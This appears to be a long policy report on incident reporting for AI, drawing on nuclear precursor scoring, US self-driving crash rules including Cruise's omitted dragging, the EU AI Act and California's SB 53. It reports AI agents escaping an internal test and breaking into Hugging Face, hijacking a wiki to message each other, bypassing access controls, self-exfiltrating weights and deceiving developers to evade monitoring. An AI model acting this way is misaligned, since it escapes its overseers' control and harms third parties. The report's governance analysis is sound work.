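Each score is calculated from a model of a particular plant. In 2023, the failure of one diesel generator at Sequoyah scored 10 in a million for Unit 1 and 5 in a million for Unit 2. To calculate a score, analysts need a list of the ways an accident could unfold and a failure rate for each component involved. These rates come from historical data, component tests and expert judgement (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025, *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*).

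A new reactor design needs a new model. Some components and their failure rates may carry over, but the accident sequences can be different, and until the design has run for a while, more of the numbers have to come from tests and judgement. An event may get a low score simply because nobody thought to include its accident sequence in the model. The NRC found no new failure modes or mechanisms in its review of 2015–2024, which is fairly good evidence that its models suit the existing plants, but much weaker evidence about models of new designs.

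Analysts also have to choose which circumstances to hold fixed. A calculation for Davis-Besse that holds power at 9% would show how close that plant came to an accident that day. The Babcock & Wilcox engineer was worried about the same failure at full power, which was the danger the Three Mile Island operators needed to know about.

### Is there an equivalent for AI?

For the AI agent that gets past a faulty access control, reaches a server and does nothing there, an equivalent score would be the probability that such an event ends in serious harm, given the safeguards that remained. Calculating it would require knowing what the agent might have done next, which monitors or people might have stopped it, and how often each of them fails.

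For today's AI systems, most of that information does not exist. Classical risk assessment assumes that engineers can identify in advance how a system might fail. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that this assumption does not hold for general-purpose systems in open-ended environments. Touzet and colleagues add that there is little historical data and that the dependencies between steps are hard to model. They also point out that developers have no complete blueprint of a model's inner workings, because its structure comes from training. A new AI architecture could make even our partial knowledge out of date.

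There appears to be no published proposal to score AI incidents this way as they come in, but some of the pieces exist. Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapted probabilistic risk assessment to AI with a formula that Touzet and colleagues quote:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, if it exists) × P(harm occurs, if someone misuses it)

The formula is meant for assessing a system, but it can be adapted to score a near miss. With invented values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.01 for its three factors, the probability is 0.001. If an incident then shows that the capability exists and that someone has misused it, the first two factors become 1, leaving a conditional probability of 0.01. There is least evidence for the last factor, so Wisakanto and colleagues use broad bands of likelihood instead of precise figures. Other researchers have asked cybersecurity experts to estimate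 how likely attackers would be to complete a given step with help from an AI model of known ability. Jackson and colleagues also discuss Bayesian networks, diagrams of conditional probabilities that can represent shared causes and that analysts can update after an incident. Experts still have to supply many of the probabilities, and often find it hard to give well-calibrated ones.

Robots are an easier case because engineers know their parts and can measure their movements. *Toward Machine Risk Perception* (2026) proposes estimating the accident probability of humanoid robots from precursors such as deviations in balance and perception. Its model gives a probability of about 0.8 when three distinct precursors coincide. About 73% of the accidents it analyses involved precursors that overlapped within 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, so such a score could help the robot's control system react but would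 come much too late for a report to a regulator.

Other proposals do not use probabilities. Gomez and Machado (2026), in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, sort incidents by eight criteria, one of which covers near misses. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), which borrows partly from nuclear regulation, would have developers prepare a case for each system before deployment, so that they settle in advance what counts as an incident. Both approaches would be easier to run than a scoring programme, but a regulator could not use either to determine whether one near miss was a hundred times more dangerous than another.

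Unlike nuclear engineers, AI developers can run the incident again. If the logs are good enough, a developer could restore the agent to the moment before it reached the server, start it a thousand times in an isolated copy of the environment, and count how often it does damage and how often the monitors catch it. This would measure some of the branches directly, including failures with a shared cause, but ruling out small probabilities would take many runs. If none of 1,000 independent runs ends badly, the true probability could still be as high as about 0.003 (at 95% confidence), three times the NRC's threshold for a significant precursor. Reaching the basic threshold of 1 in a million would take about three million clean runs. The agent may also behave differently in the copy than it did on the real server, and more runs would not fix that.

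## Self-driving cars: the US crash-reporting order since 2021

Airliners and reactors offer lessons for AI only by analogy, but self-driving cars are AI systems themselves. Companies that make or run them in the United States have had to report crashes to the federal government for more than five years. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, created this duty in *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021). NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice explaining why the agency is keeping the order, calls it an "early-warning mechanism" for safety defects.

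### Who reports, and when

The order covers two kinds of system. A Level 2 driver-assistance system can steer and control speed at the same time, but the driver has to pay attention throughout. An automated driving system (Levels 3 to 5) does all the driving, at least in some conditions. The second group includes robotaxis and prototypes with a safety driver on board.

Only companies that NHTSA has named and formally served with the order must report crashes. In 2026 there were 106, including carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers such as Nvidia. A crash on a public road is reportable if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, or if someone tried to switch it on during that time. This rule covers crashes in which the system hands control back to the driver just before impact.

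NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), the version now in force, sets these deadlines:

| Most serious result of the crash | Driver assistance (Level 2) | Automated driving (Levels 3–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag going off, or an impact with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | No report | 5 days |
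| Property damage above $1,000 | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The order defines a crash broadly, including cases where the automated car touched nothing but allegedly contributed to someone else's collision, for example by braking. The reporting period starts when the company has "notice" of a crash, which can come from the car's own data, a news story or a lawsuit. The company need not have verified the information, so it cannot delay reporting by investigating first. It has no duty to report a crash it never hears about. Fines for late, incomplete or untruthful reports can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

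### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The deadlines used to be tighter. Companies had one day to report the most serious crashes and had to send an update after ten. An amendment in 2023 added a five-day track for less serious crashes and revised the definition of "engaged", as Walters and Watkins (2023), in *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, explain. In early 2025 there was speculation that the new administration would repeal the order altogether, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. Instead, the agency eased it from June of that year. It

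- replaced the one-day deadline with five days and dropped the ten-day update;
- stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only trigger was a tow-away;
- dropped many minor crashes in which another vehicle hit the automated car;
- let one company report on behalf of several; and
- no longer made companies with nothing to report confirm this every month.

NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* gives the reasons for the longer deadline. The one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency's follow-up often did not start for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. The longer deadline therefore probably does little harm, because a faster report is no use if nobody acts on it sooner. Ending the monthly confirmations may matter more. A company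 that files nothing may have had no crashes or may have failed to report them, and it no longer has to confirm in writing that it had none. NHTSA does check police reports, news stories and consumer complaints for crashes that companies should have reported.

In 2026 NHTSA asked for comments on the order and received fourteen. Some proposed requiring companies to report near misses or mileage, or adding independent checks on the reports. NHTSA left the order unchanged, largely because these additions would have put an extra burden on companies. The current version expires in April 2028, three years after the agency issued it, but NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

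### The same trigger for every design

Engineers can build a driving system from separate modules, where one program identifies objects in the sensor data, another predicts where they will go and a third plans a path. Or they can train a single neural network to turn camera images directly into steering and speed. Many systems fall somewhere in between.

The order does not distinguish between driving systems built from separate modules and those built as a single network. It defines an automated driving system as hardware and software that can together perform the whole driving task on a sustained basis, and a collision triggers the duty to report. A company could have replaced its modules with a single network at any time since 2021 without changing its reporting duties. Those duties also do not depend on how much computing power went into training or whether the system has model weights.

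This is good evidence that a reporting duty can keep working when the architecture changes. But cars are an easy case, because people recognised crashes long before cars had software, and general-purpose AI has no single outcome that is so easy to identify.

Defining systems by what they do doesn't remove every dispute. NHTSA found that companies had reported driver-assistance systems as automated driving systems and vice versa. The two groups have different reporting triggers, so a wrong label can determine whether a minor crash is reported to the agency.

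### From reports to recalls

NHTSA has reviewed thousands of reports since 2021. It now expects about 9,100 new ones a year, 3,704 on driver assistance and 5,425 on automated driving. The agency says the driver-assistance reports have informed "numerous" investigations, which is too vague to work out how often a report contributes to one.

One recent case shows the process working. On 6 May 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a self-driving car developer on the order's list, after 16 reported crashes in Texas. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* describes cars that changed lanes into other vehicles, failed to slow for stopped ones and struck objects partly blocking the lane. Every car had a safety monitor in the driver's seat. One crash caused a minor injury that did not require hospital treatment. On 20 August,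 106 days after opening the investigation, the agency received a recall notice for 223 vehicles. Their software could make them change lanes or merge without yielding, and Avride was to update all of them by the end of the month.

This is roughly how early warning should work. A series of mostly minor collisions revealed a fault, which was fixed before it seriously hurt anyone. A rule that required reports only for deaths and hospital treatment would apparently have missed all 16 crashes.

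comma.ai makes openpilot, driver-assistance software that owners add to their cars. NHTSA began investigating the company at a much later stage, in September 2026, after five crashes into stopped vehicles had killed three people and injured eleven others (Lambert, 2026, *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*). comma.ai is also on the order's list, but the order does not cover minor crashes involving driver assistance. If openpilot had earlier bumped into stopped cars at low speed, the company would not have had to report it.

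Driver-assistance companies may also know less about their crashes. NHTSA says automated driving systems tend to have more sensors and better data links than driver-assistance systems. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report*, a guide to the published data, warns that access to crash data may affect what companies report. A robotaxi operator normally learns of a crash from the car, but a company that sells driver assistance to private owners may first hear of one from a customer or a lawyer.

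### Dangerous driving without a crash

Companies do not have to report when a self-driving car runs a red light but hits no one. NHTSA can investigate such events if it learns of them, but in 2026 it declined to require reports of near misses because this would increase the burden on companies. That concern is fair, given how many near misses there might be. Still, near misses should be easier to define for automated cars than in most fields, because the cars already measure the distance and speed of nearby objects. A rule could set limits for both, much as the NTSB did with radar data after the collision near Washington.

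Interference with emergency vehicles is a serious hazard that came to light without crash reports. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of it, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* mentions police cars, fire engines and ambulances. If a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without hitting anything, a patient could die, yet the order would not require the operator to report it. The agency has to learn of such cases from complaints, the press or the emergency services. The administration was also working on new requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

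The same gap applied to Waymo's freeway problems in November 2026. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo told Fortune that no collisions or injuries resulted. If that is right, the order didn't require a report. If one of the cars had damaged a traffic cone, Waymo would have had to report it by mid-December.

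Carscoops reported at the end of that month that Waymo had also issued two safety recalls. Recalls come under a separate law, which requires manufacturers to tell NHTSA about a safety defect whether or not it has caused a crash. That law can cover hazards that the crash order misses, but usually only once the company has concluded that a defect exists.

### What Cruise left out

The order's best-known failure involved a crash that Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, reported on time. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and started to pull over, according to Fortune (2024). The car dragged the woman about 20 feet and severely injured her. It could have gone as far as 100 feet, according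 to Luu's notes on the later investigation. It stopped sooner because its wheels were turning at different speeds, which the software classified as a failed sensor.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel carried out that investigation for Cruise and its owner, and Cruise (2024) released it. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer told colleagues that the car had moved again after stopping. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials later that day. Senior staff were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed their car for the first collision. They planned to show officials the full video and let it "speak for itself".

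Cruise employees met NHTSA by videoconference that morning and did not mention the dragging, and a technical fault kept the part of the video showing it from playing. Cruise sent the agency the full video in the early afternoon and filed its one-day report about an hour later. The form called for a description of what happened before, during and after the crash, but Cruise left out the dragging. The ten-day report, filed on 11 October, also omitted it. Luu notes that a paralegal filed that report and that nobody had told the paralegal to add anything. Cruise first described the dragging in a report to NHTSA on 3 November.

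By then the dragging was public. San Francisco police, fire and transport officials had seen the full video on 3 October, without technical problems, and asked about the dragging. Forbes published the story on 6 October, citing a local politician. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had learned of the dragging only from another government agency, and on 24 October it suspended the driverless permit it had issued to Cruise. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars (Chapman, 2024, *NHTSA*).

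In September 2024, NHTSA's *Consent Order*, a settlement with Cruise, imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty. Cruise had by then reviewed its older reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Two months later, the company agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. Quinn Emanuel had concluded that the evidence did not show that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. But according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, the company accepted responsibility for a charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. Prosecutors agreed to drop the case if Cruise complied with a three-year agreement.

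A stricter deadline would not have helped, since Cruise met both of the early ones. Under today's rules the first report would have been due on 7 October, a day after the Forbes story. NHTSA had the video before the written report, so someone at the agency who watched the video to the end could have spotted the omission that afternoon. People outside the company, not Cruise's reports, made the dragging public. When an AI agent misbehaves on its developer's servers, there may be no outside witnesses, and a similar omission could go unnoticed.

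Other reports have been late. In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding that many of its crash reports had arrived several months after the crashes. Tesla should have submitted most of them within one or five days of learning about the crash. Tesla told the agency that a problem with its data collection had caused the delays and that it had fixed the problem.

### Crashes per mile

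In voluntary aviation reporting, nobody knows what share of events goes unreported. A compulsory system should reduce that problem, at least for fleets that record everything. But the order does not require companies to report how far their cars have driven.

Suppose company A reports 40 crashes and company B reports 20. A looks worse. Now suppose that A's cars drove 10 million miles and B's drove 2 million:

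A: 40 / 10 = 4 crashes per million miles

B: 20 / 2 = 10 crashes per million miles

Suppose company A reports 40 crashes over 10 million miles and company B reports 20 over 2 million. B's cars crash two and a half times as often per mile, but the order doesn't collect the mileage needed to calculate this, only the crashes.

The same gap makes trends hard to read. If B drives 6 million miles the next year and has 36 crashes, its count rises by 80% while its rate falls from 10 to 6 per million miles. Avride said its own incidents had steadily become less frequent relative to mileage, but nobody could check that from the crash reports alone.

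Even with mileage data, some comparisons would be misleading, because city streets and freeways carry different risks and a company that hears about only half of its crashes will appear twice as safe as it is. Rates based on few crashes are also unreliable. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between A and B with 40 and 20 crashes. If they instead had 4 crashes in 1 million miles and 2 in 200,000, their rates would be the same, but the difference between them could easily be luck.

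NHTSA responds that it did not design the order for comparing companies and can ask for mileage once it investigates. That is reasonable if the aim is to find defects, since a single crash was enough to reveal the fault in Cruise's cars. It is less convincing for early warning, because a rise in crashes is much more worrying if mileage is flat than if it has doubled. The agency would want to know which before deciding whether to investigate.

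It did get this information from Cruise. The 2024 settlement required the company to report its number of vehicles and miles driven, broken down by zip code, every 90 days. Cruise also had to list the traffic violations it knew its cars had committed, including those that did not lead to a crash.

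## The EU AI Act: serious-incident duties

The EU's 2024 AI Act covers recruitment software, credit scoring, medical tools and the large language models that many products now run on. Its reporting duties depend on whether a "serious incident" has occurred, which is a broader and less simple trigger than a car crash.

Article 73 places a duty on providers of high-risk AI systems, the companies that put systems on the market for uses the Act treats as especially risky to health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 55 places a duty on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP falls into this category. Both duties can apply to a single product if a company builds a high-risk system on another company's model. As of December 2026, only the duty on model providers applies.

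### What makes an incident serious

Article 3(49) counts an AI system's incident or malfunction as serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" one of these outcomes:

- someone's death, or serious harm to their health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

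The Act does not define "incident" or say how much harm is serious. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) tries to fill these gaps for high-risk systems, and lists an early-warning system as the first aim of the reporting duty. Under the draft, almost anything can count as an incident, including misclassifications, drops in accuracy and temporary downtime. Whether an incident is serious depends on the harm it leads to.

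Some of the harm thresholds are fairly low. Serious harm to health includes any condition that puts a person in hospital. Damage to property has to make the thing unusable for its purpose and exceed 5% of the purchase price. The infrastructure threshold is much higher because the disruption must be irreversible, as when an operator loses patient records that nobody can restore, or a substation that would take years to replace. A large blackout that engineers fix within a day would apparently not qualify, although it might be the best available warning of a worse one. (If nobody yet knows whether the damage is permanent, the Commission wants an initial report anyway.)

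The fundamental-rights category can apply before anyone suffers physical or financial damage, for example when a recruitment system excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. But the Commission reads it narrowly, to cover only significant interference on a large scale. It argues that authorities would otherwise receive information about incidents that call for no action.

The system must also have caused the harm, or probably caused it. The Commission's test is whether the harm would have happened in the same form without the incident. Indirect causes count, so a doctor's final decision does not exempt the provider if it was based on the system's wrong analysis of a scan. The draft excludes cases where users made unexpected errors or used the system in ways the provider could not reasonably have foreseen.

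### Who reports a high-risk system

The provider reports the incident to the market surveillance authority (the national body that enforces product rules) in the member state where it occurred. Some reports go instead to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, mainly when one company makes both the system and its underlying model.

*Article 73*, as given on the European Commission's page, allows up to 15 days to report a serious incident in most cases, ten after a death, and two after an irreversible disruption of infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states). The period starts when the provider, "or, where applicable, the deployer", becomes aware of the incident. Even within these limits, a provider has to report immediately once it has established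 that a causal link between the AI system and the incident exists or is reasonably likely, and after a death as soon as it suspects one. It may send an incomplete report first.

A deployer is an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or a bank. It must immediately report a serious incident to the provider, then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. Under the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties.

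The provider then has to investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. According to the draft, software updates and changes to log files can count as alterations. This rule is useful for AI because the evidence is usually on the provider's own computers. But the provider still investigates itself, unlike an airline after a crash.

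The authority has seven days from the notification to take "appropriate measures", and it must notify the Commission immediately whether or not it has acted. A deadline for the regulator is a sensible response to failures like the one before Three Mile Island, but it guarantees little, because an authority may decide that waiting for the provider's investigation is the appropriate measure.

### Who reports a general-purpose model

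A single clause, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, sets out the duty on model providers. Providers must track and document serious incidents and possible ways to correct them, and report relevant information "without undue delay" to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

The Act sets no deadlines in days for GPAI providers. These are in the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which providers can sign voluntarily and use to show they comply with the law. OpenAI is a full signatory. The Code's deadlines mostly match those in Article 73, with one important addition.

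| Event | High-risk systems (Article 73) | Systemic-risk models (Code) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement that is also a serious incident | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No such category | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

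The five-day category includes cyberattacks and the "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, meaning that an unauthorised person or the model itself has accessed or moved them. Unlike California's rule on access to weights, it does not require that anybody was hurt. This category is the closest thing in the EU rules to an early-warning trigger.

Under the Code, reporting deadlines run from when a company learns, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved in an incident. The initial report must cover the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the company's response, and any actions it recommends to the authorities. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include a root cause analysis,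 with the inputs and outputs involved and any safeguards that failed. Companies must keep the records for at least five years.

A model provider may never see what happens inside its customers' products. The Code therefore asks signatories to look for incidents in media reports, social media posts, research papers and incident databases, and to tell customers and users how to report incidents directly. This is better than relying on the provider's own logs, but it works mainly for harms that someone else has already noticed and traced to the model.

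### What is in force in December 2026

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. The Commission could not enforce it for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to require corrective measures, ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in serious cases, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) mentions a transitional period for models on the market before August 2025, so a provider first has to check which of its models the rules already cover.

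Article 73 was also due to apply from August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus came into force and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 73 is in a different chapter of the Act from the main requirements for high-risk systems, but it binds only the providers of such systems, so it presumably applies from the same dates. A grace period for systems already on the market may keep some older ones exempt for longer.

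The guidance is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft on 26 September and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). No final version seems to have appeared, so the Commission's test for causation, its 24-hour rule for deployers and its 5% rule for property are still provisional. The draft doesn't cover general-purpose models, for which the Commission published a separate reporting template in November 2025.

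### A worked example

Suppose a hospital uses a program to rank emergency patients by urgency. A small software company built the program on a large developer's general-purpose model, which has systemic risk. On 1 March 2028 the program wrongly gives a patient low priority, and the patient dies before a doctor sees them. The Act lists emergency triage among its high-risk uses. Assume for now that the program does not legally count as a medical device, and that the company started selling it in January 2028, after the new rules took effect.

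On 6 March the hospital reviews the case and suspects that the ranking contributed to the death. It has to tell the software company by 7 March, and then the national authority. If the company first hears of the death on 7 March, it has until 17 March to report to the authority in the hospital's country, and must report sooner if it already suspects that the ranking contributed. If the deadline ran from the day the hospital became aware, as the words "where applicable, the deployer" might allow, it would be 16 March. An authority that receives the report on 17 March has to take appropriate measures by 24 March.

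Suppose the model's developer first hears of the incident on 20 March, when the software company tells it that the wrong ranking came from the model's output. Under the Code, the developer's initial report to the AI Office is due by 30 March, 29 days after the death, and its first update by 27 April. If it resolves the incident on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July. The Commission should have heard about the death earlier from the national authority, but probably without much detail about the model.

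If the program is a medical device, as much clinical software is, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. The company would report the death under the EU's medical-device rules instead. It would have to report under Article 73 if it found, for example, that the program ranked patients from one ethnic group lower across thousands of cases. The model developer's duty would stay the same.

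If the death had happened in December 2026, the software company would have no duty under Article 73, because the postponed rules would not yet apply to it. The model developer would already have to report, and for the next year it would be the only one of the two with a duty under the AI Act, even though it is further from the patient and likely to find out last.

Suppose the patient was so ill that they might have died anyway. After a death, the software company needs only a suspicion, not proof, to report, and its report can be incomplete. But the ten days run from awareness of a *serious incident*, and an event is a serious incident only if it led to the harm. A company that sincerely believes the ranking made no difference could therefore argue that it was never aware of a serious incident and that the ten days never began. The model developer could make the same argument if it thinks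 the software company's instructions to the model were at fault. A cautious lawyer would advise both to report. If a nurse had entered the wrong symptoms, though, the software company might have a good reason not to report, because the draft excludes unexpected errors by users.

### Near misses and internal tests

If the program instead ranks fifty patients wrongly and a nurse notices every time, nobody has to report anything, because the errors did not lead to harm.

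The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident "could have, but ultimately did not, materialise". Signatories have to report patterns from their monitoring that they can reasonably assume "to be connected to the serious incident", and the Code gives near-miss data as an example. So a near miss enters a report only as background to a serious incident, and the AI Office would learn about it only after that incident had happened.

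Other EU laws have broader triggers. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive for important services, an operator must report an incident that is "capable of causing" severe disruption. A directive on critical infrastructure covers incidents that could significantly disrupt essential services. EU lawmakers have therefore written triggers that do not require actual harm, but they chose not to put one in Article 3(49).

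Training and internal testing are mostly outside the Act. Article 2(8) exempts "research, testing and development" of systems and models that are not yet on the market or in service, except for tests in real-world conditions. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that Article 3(63) excludes models from the definition of a general-purpose model while companies use them for "research, development or prototyping activities" before release. MLex (2026) pointed out in September that it is unclear what happens when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems.

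That question had become a practical one two months earlier.

### OpenAI's reports to the EU

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an internal test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The company notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI.

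Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the breach. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that it probably fell outside the reporting rules, because OpenAI was testing an unreleased model internally and Article 55 concerns models on the market. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026) says the answer depends on the consequences, some of which were still under investigation that month.

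There is a decent case that this incident was reportable, and the strongest fact supporting it is that a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part alongside the unreleased one. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe. OpenAI had reduced that model's safeguards for the test, but the Code's definition of a model can include versions with few or no safeguards. An intrusion into another company's servers also looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. If the unreleased model had acted alone, the case would be much weaker, even though the danger would have been about the same.

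If the duty applied, the Code gave OpenAI five days to report after learning of its models' involvement. According to HSF Kramer, the company said it became aware of the problem only after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. Counting from that day, the report was due on 21 July, the same day OpenAI told the public. Updates and a root cause analysis would have followed. The Commission could not have fined OpenAI for missing a deadline, since its powers began on 2 August. GovAI points out that the EU rules did not require an independent investigation or make OpenAI routinely share the lessons with other developers.

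OpenAI filed a separate report about its agents' takeover of a disused German-language wiki in the spring. The agents spent two months posting about 18,000 messages there, partly to communicate with one another. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. A Commission spokesperson later acknowledged the report but would not say when it had arrived, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The date matters because the law requires a report "without undue delay". But nobody had stolen anything or shown any measurable harm, so it is hard to say which deadline applied, if any, and OpenAI may not have been required to report the incident.

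By November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An authority with a good reporting system would not need to ask how many incidents there had been, though the question is reasonable. Uuk also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to build the capacity to check what providers tell them, since the most demanding duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

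### Vague causation, overlapping duties and burden

Many terms in the definition of a serious incident are undefined or vague. Companies complained about the definition from early on, and DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that the vagueness makes it difficult to set up a reporting process. Gomez and colleagues argue that the causation test works for a single event with a clear sequence, like the hospital death, but fails when harm builds up over many interactions. They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Usually nobody can tell whether a particular conversation caused the harm, so no conversation is a serious incident on its own, and the Act has no rule for combining them. EU financial regulation, by contrast, requires firms to combine related IT incidents that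 have the same root cause.

One reply is that reporting exists to establish facts that nobody has yet. Arnold and Llerena (2026) make this argument in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* about US state laws, under which a company may have to settle contested questions before it knows whether to report. The EU rules partly address this problem by letting a company report on suspicion and fill in the details later. This helps with uncertainty about a particular death but does little for harms spread over millions of conversations. For those, Gomez and colleagues propose that companies watch for an abnormal change in the rate of harm.

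Overlapping reporting laws are a problem because one event can trigger several deadlines. If an AI agent breaks into a company's network and reaches personal data, EU data-protection law generally gives the company 72 hours to report the breach. NIS2 may also require an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification. Providers of AI in machinery, lifts or toys may eventually have to report the same incident under both the AI Act and the law for that product. The European Commission has promised to explain how the regimes interact.

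The Act already reduces duplicate reporting, but in doing so it splits reports among different authorities. Where a provider has an equivalent duty under another EU law, Article 73 usually requires it to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. AI built into cars and aircraft falls outside Article 73 altogether. The draft guidance applies the exception to AI in electricity, gas, water, heating, road traffic and digital infrastructure. If a program that manages a power grid caused a permanent failure, the provider would report it to the infrastructure or cybersecurity authorities. The AI authority would be told only if the program had also breached fundamental-rights obligations, for instance by cutting off poorer districts first. The two-day limit for infrastructure would therefore rarely apply to the systems it seems to have been written for. An official looking for the same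 AI fault in a grid, a hospital and a car would have to collect reports from three sets of authorities.

act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the duty on model providers will take significant effort and new processes, but should give companies a better view of how their models behave. The Commission's template states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and companies can record what they do not yet know. This offers some reassurance, but much less than the waiver that NASA's reporters get, because the Commission can still fine a company for the failure that its report reveals. Arnold and Llerena suggest reducing the burden with a simple first notice, longer deadlines for incidents that need no emergency response, and clear rules on confidentiality. Because the definition of a serious incident is so narrow, companies should have few reports to file,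 so the burden is a better argument against adding near misses than against the current duties.

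## California, New York and Illinois: critical safety incidents

California became the first US state to impose broad safety and transparency duties on developers of the most advanced AI models when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. Developers have had to report incidents under it since 1 January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect on 1 January 2027 and have nearly identical definitions. The state laws cover a few companies and a very short list of events, whereas the EU's duties apply to many companies and kinds of product. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers covered by the state laws.

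### The four kinds of incident

California's duty applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to train one. The threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, so a developer cannot stay below it by splitting the work into stages. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

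- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised modification or removal of them, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

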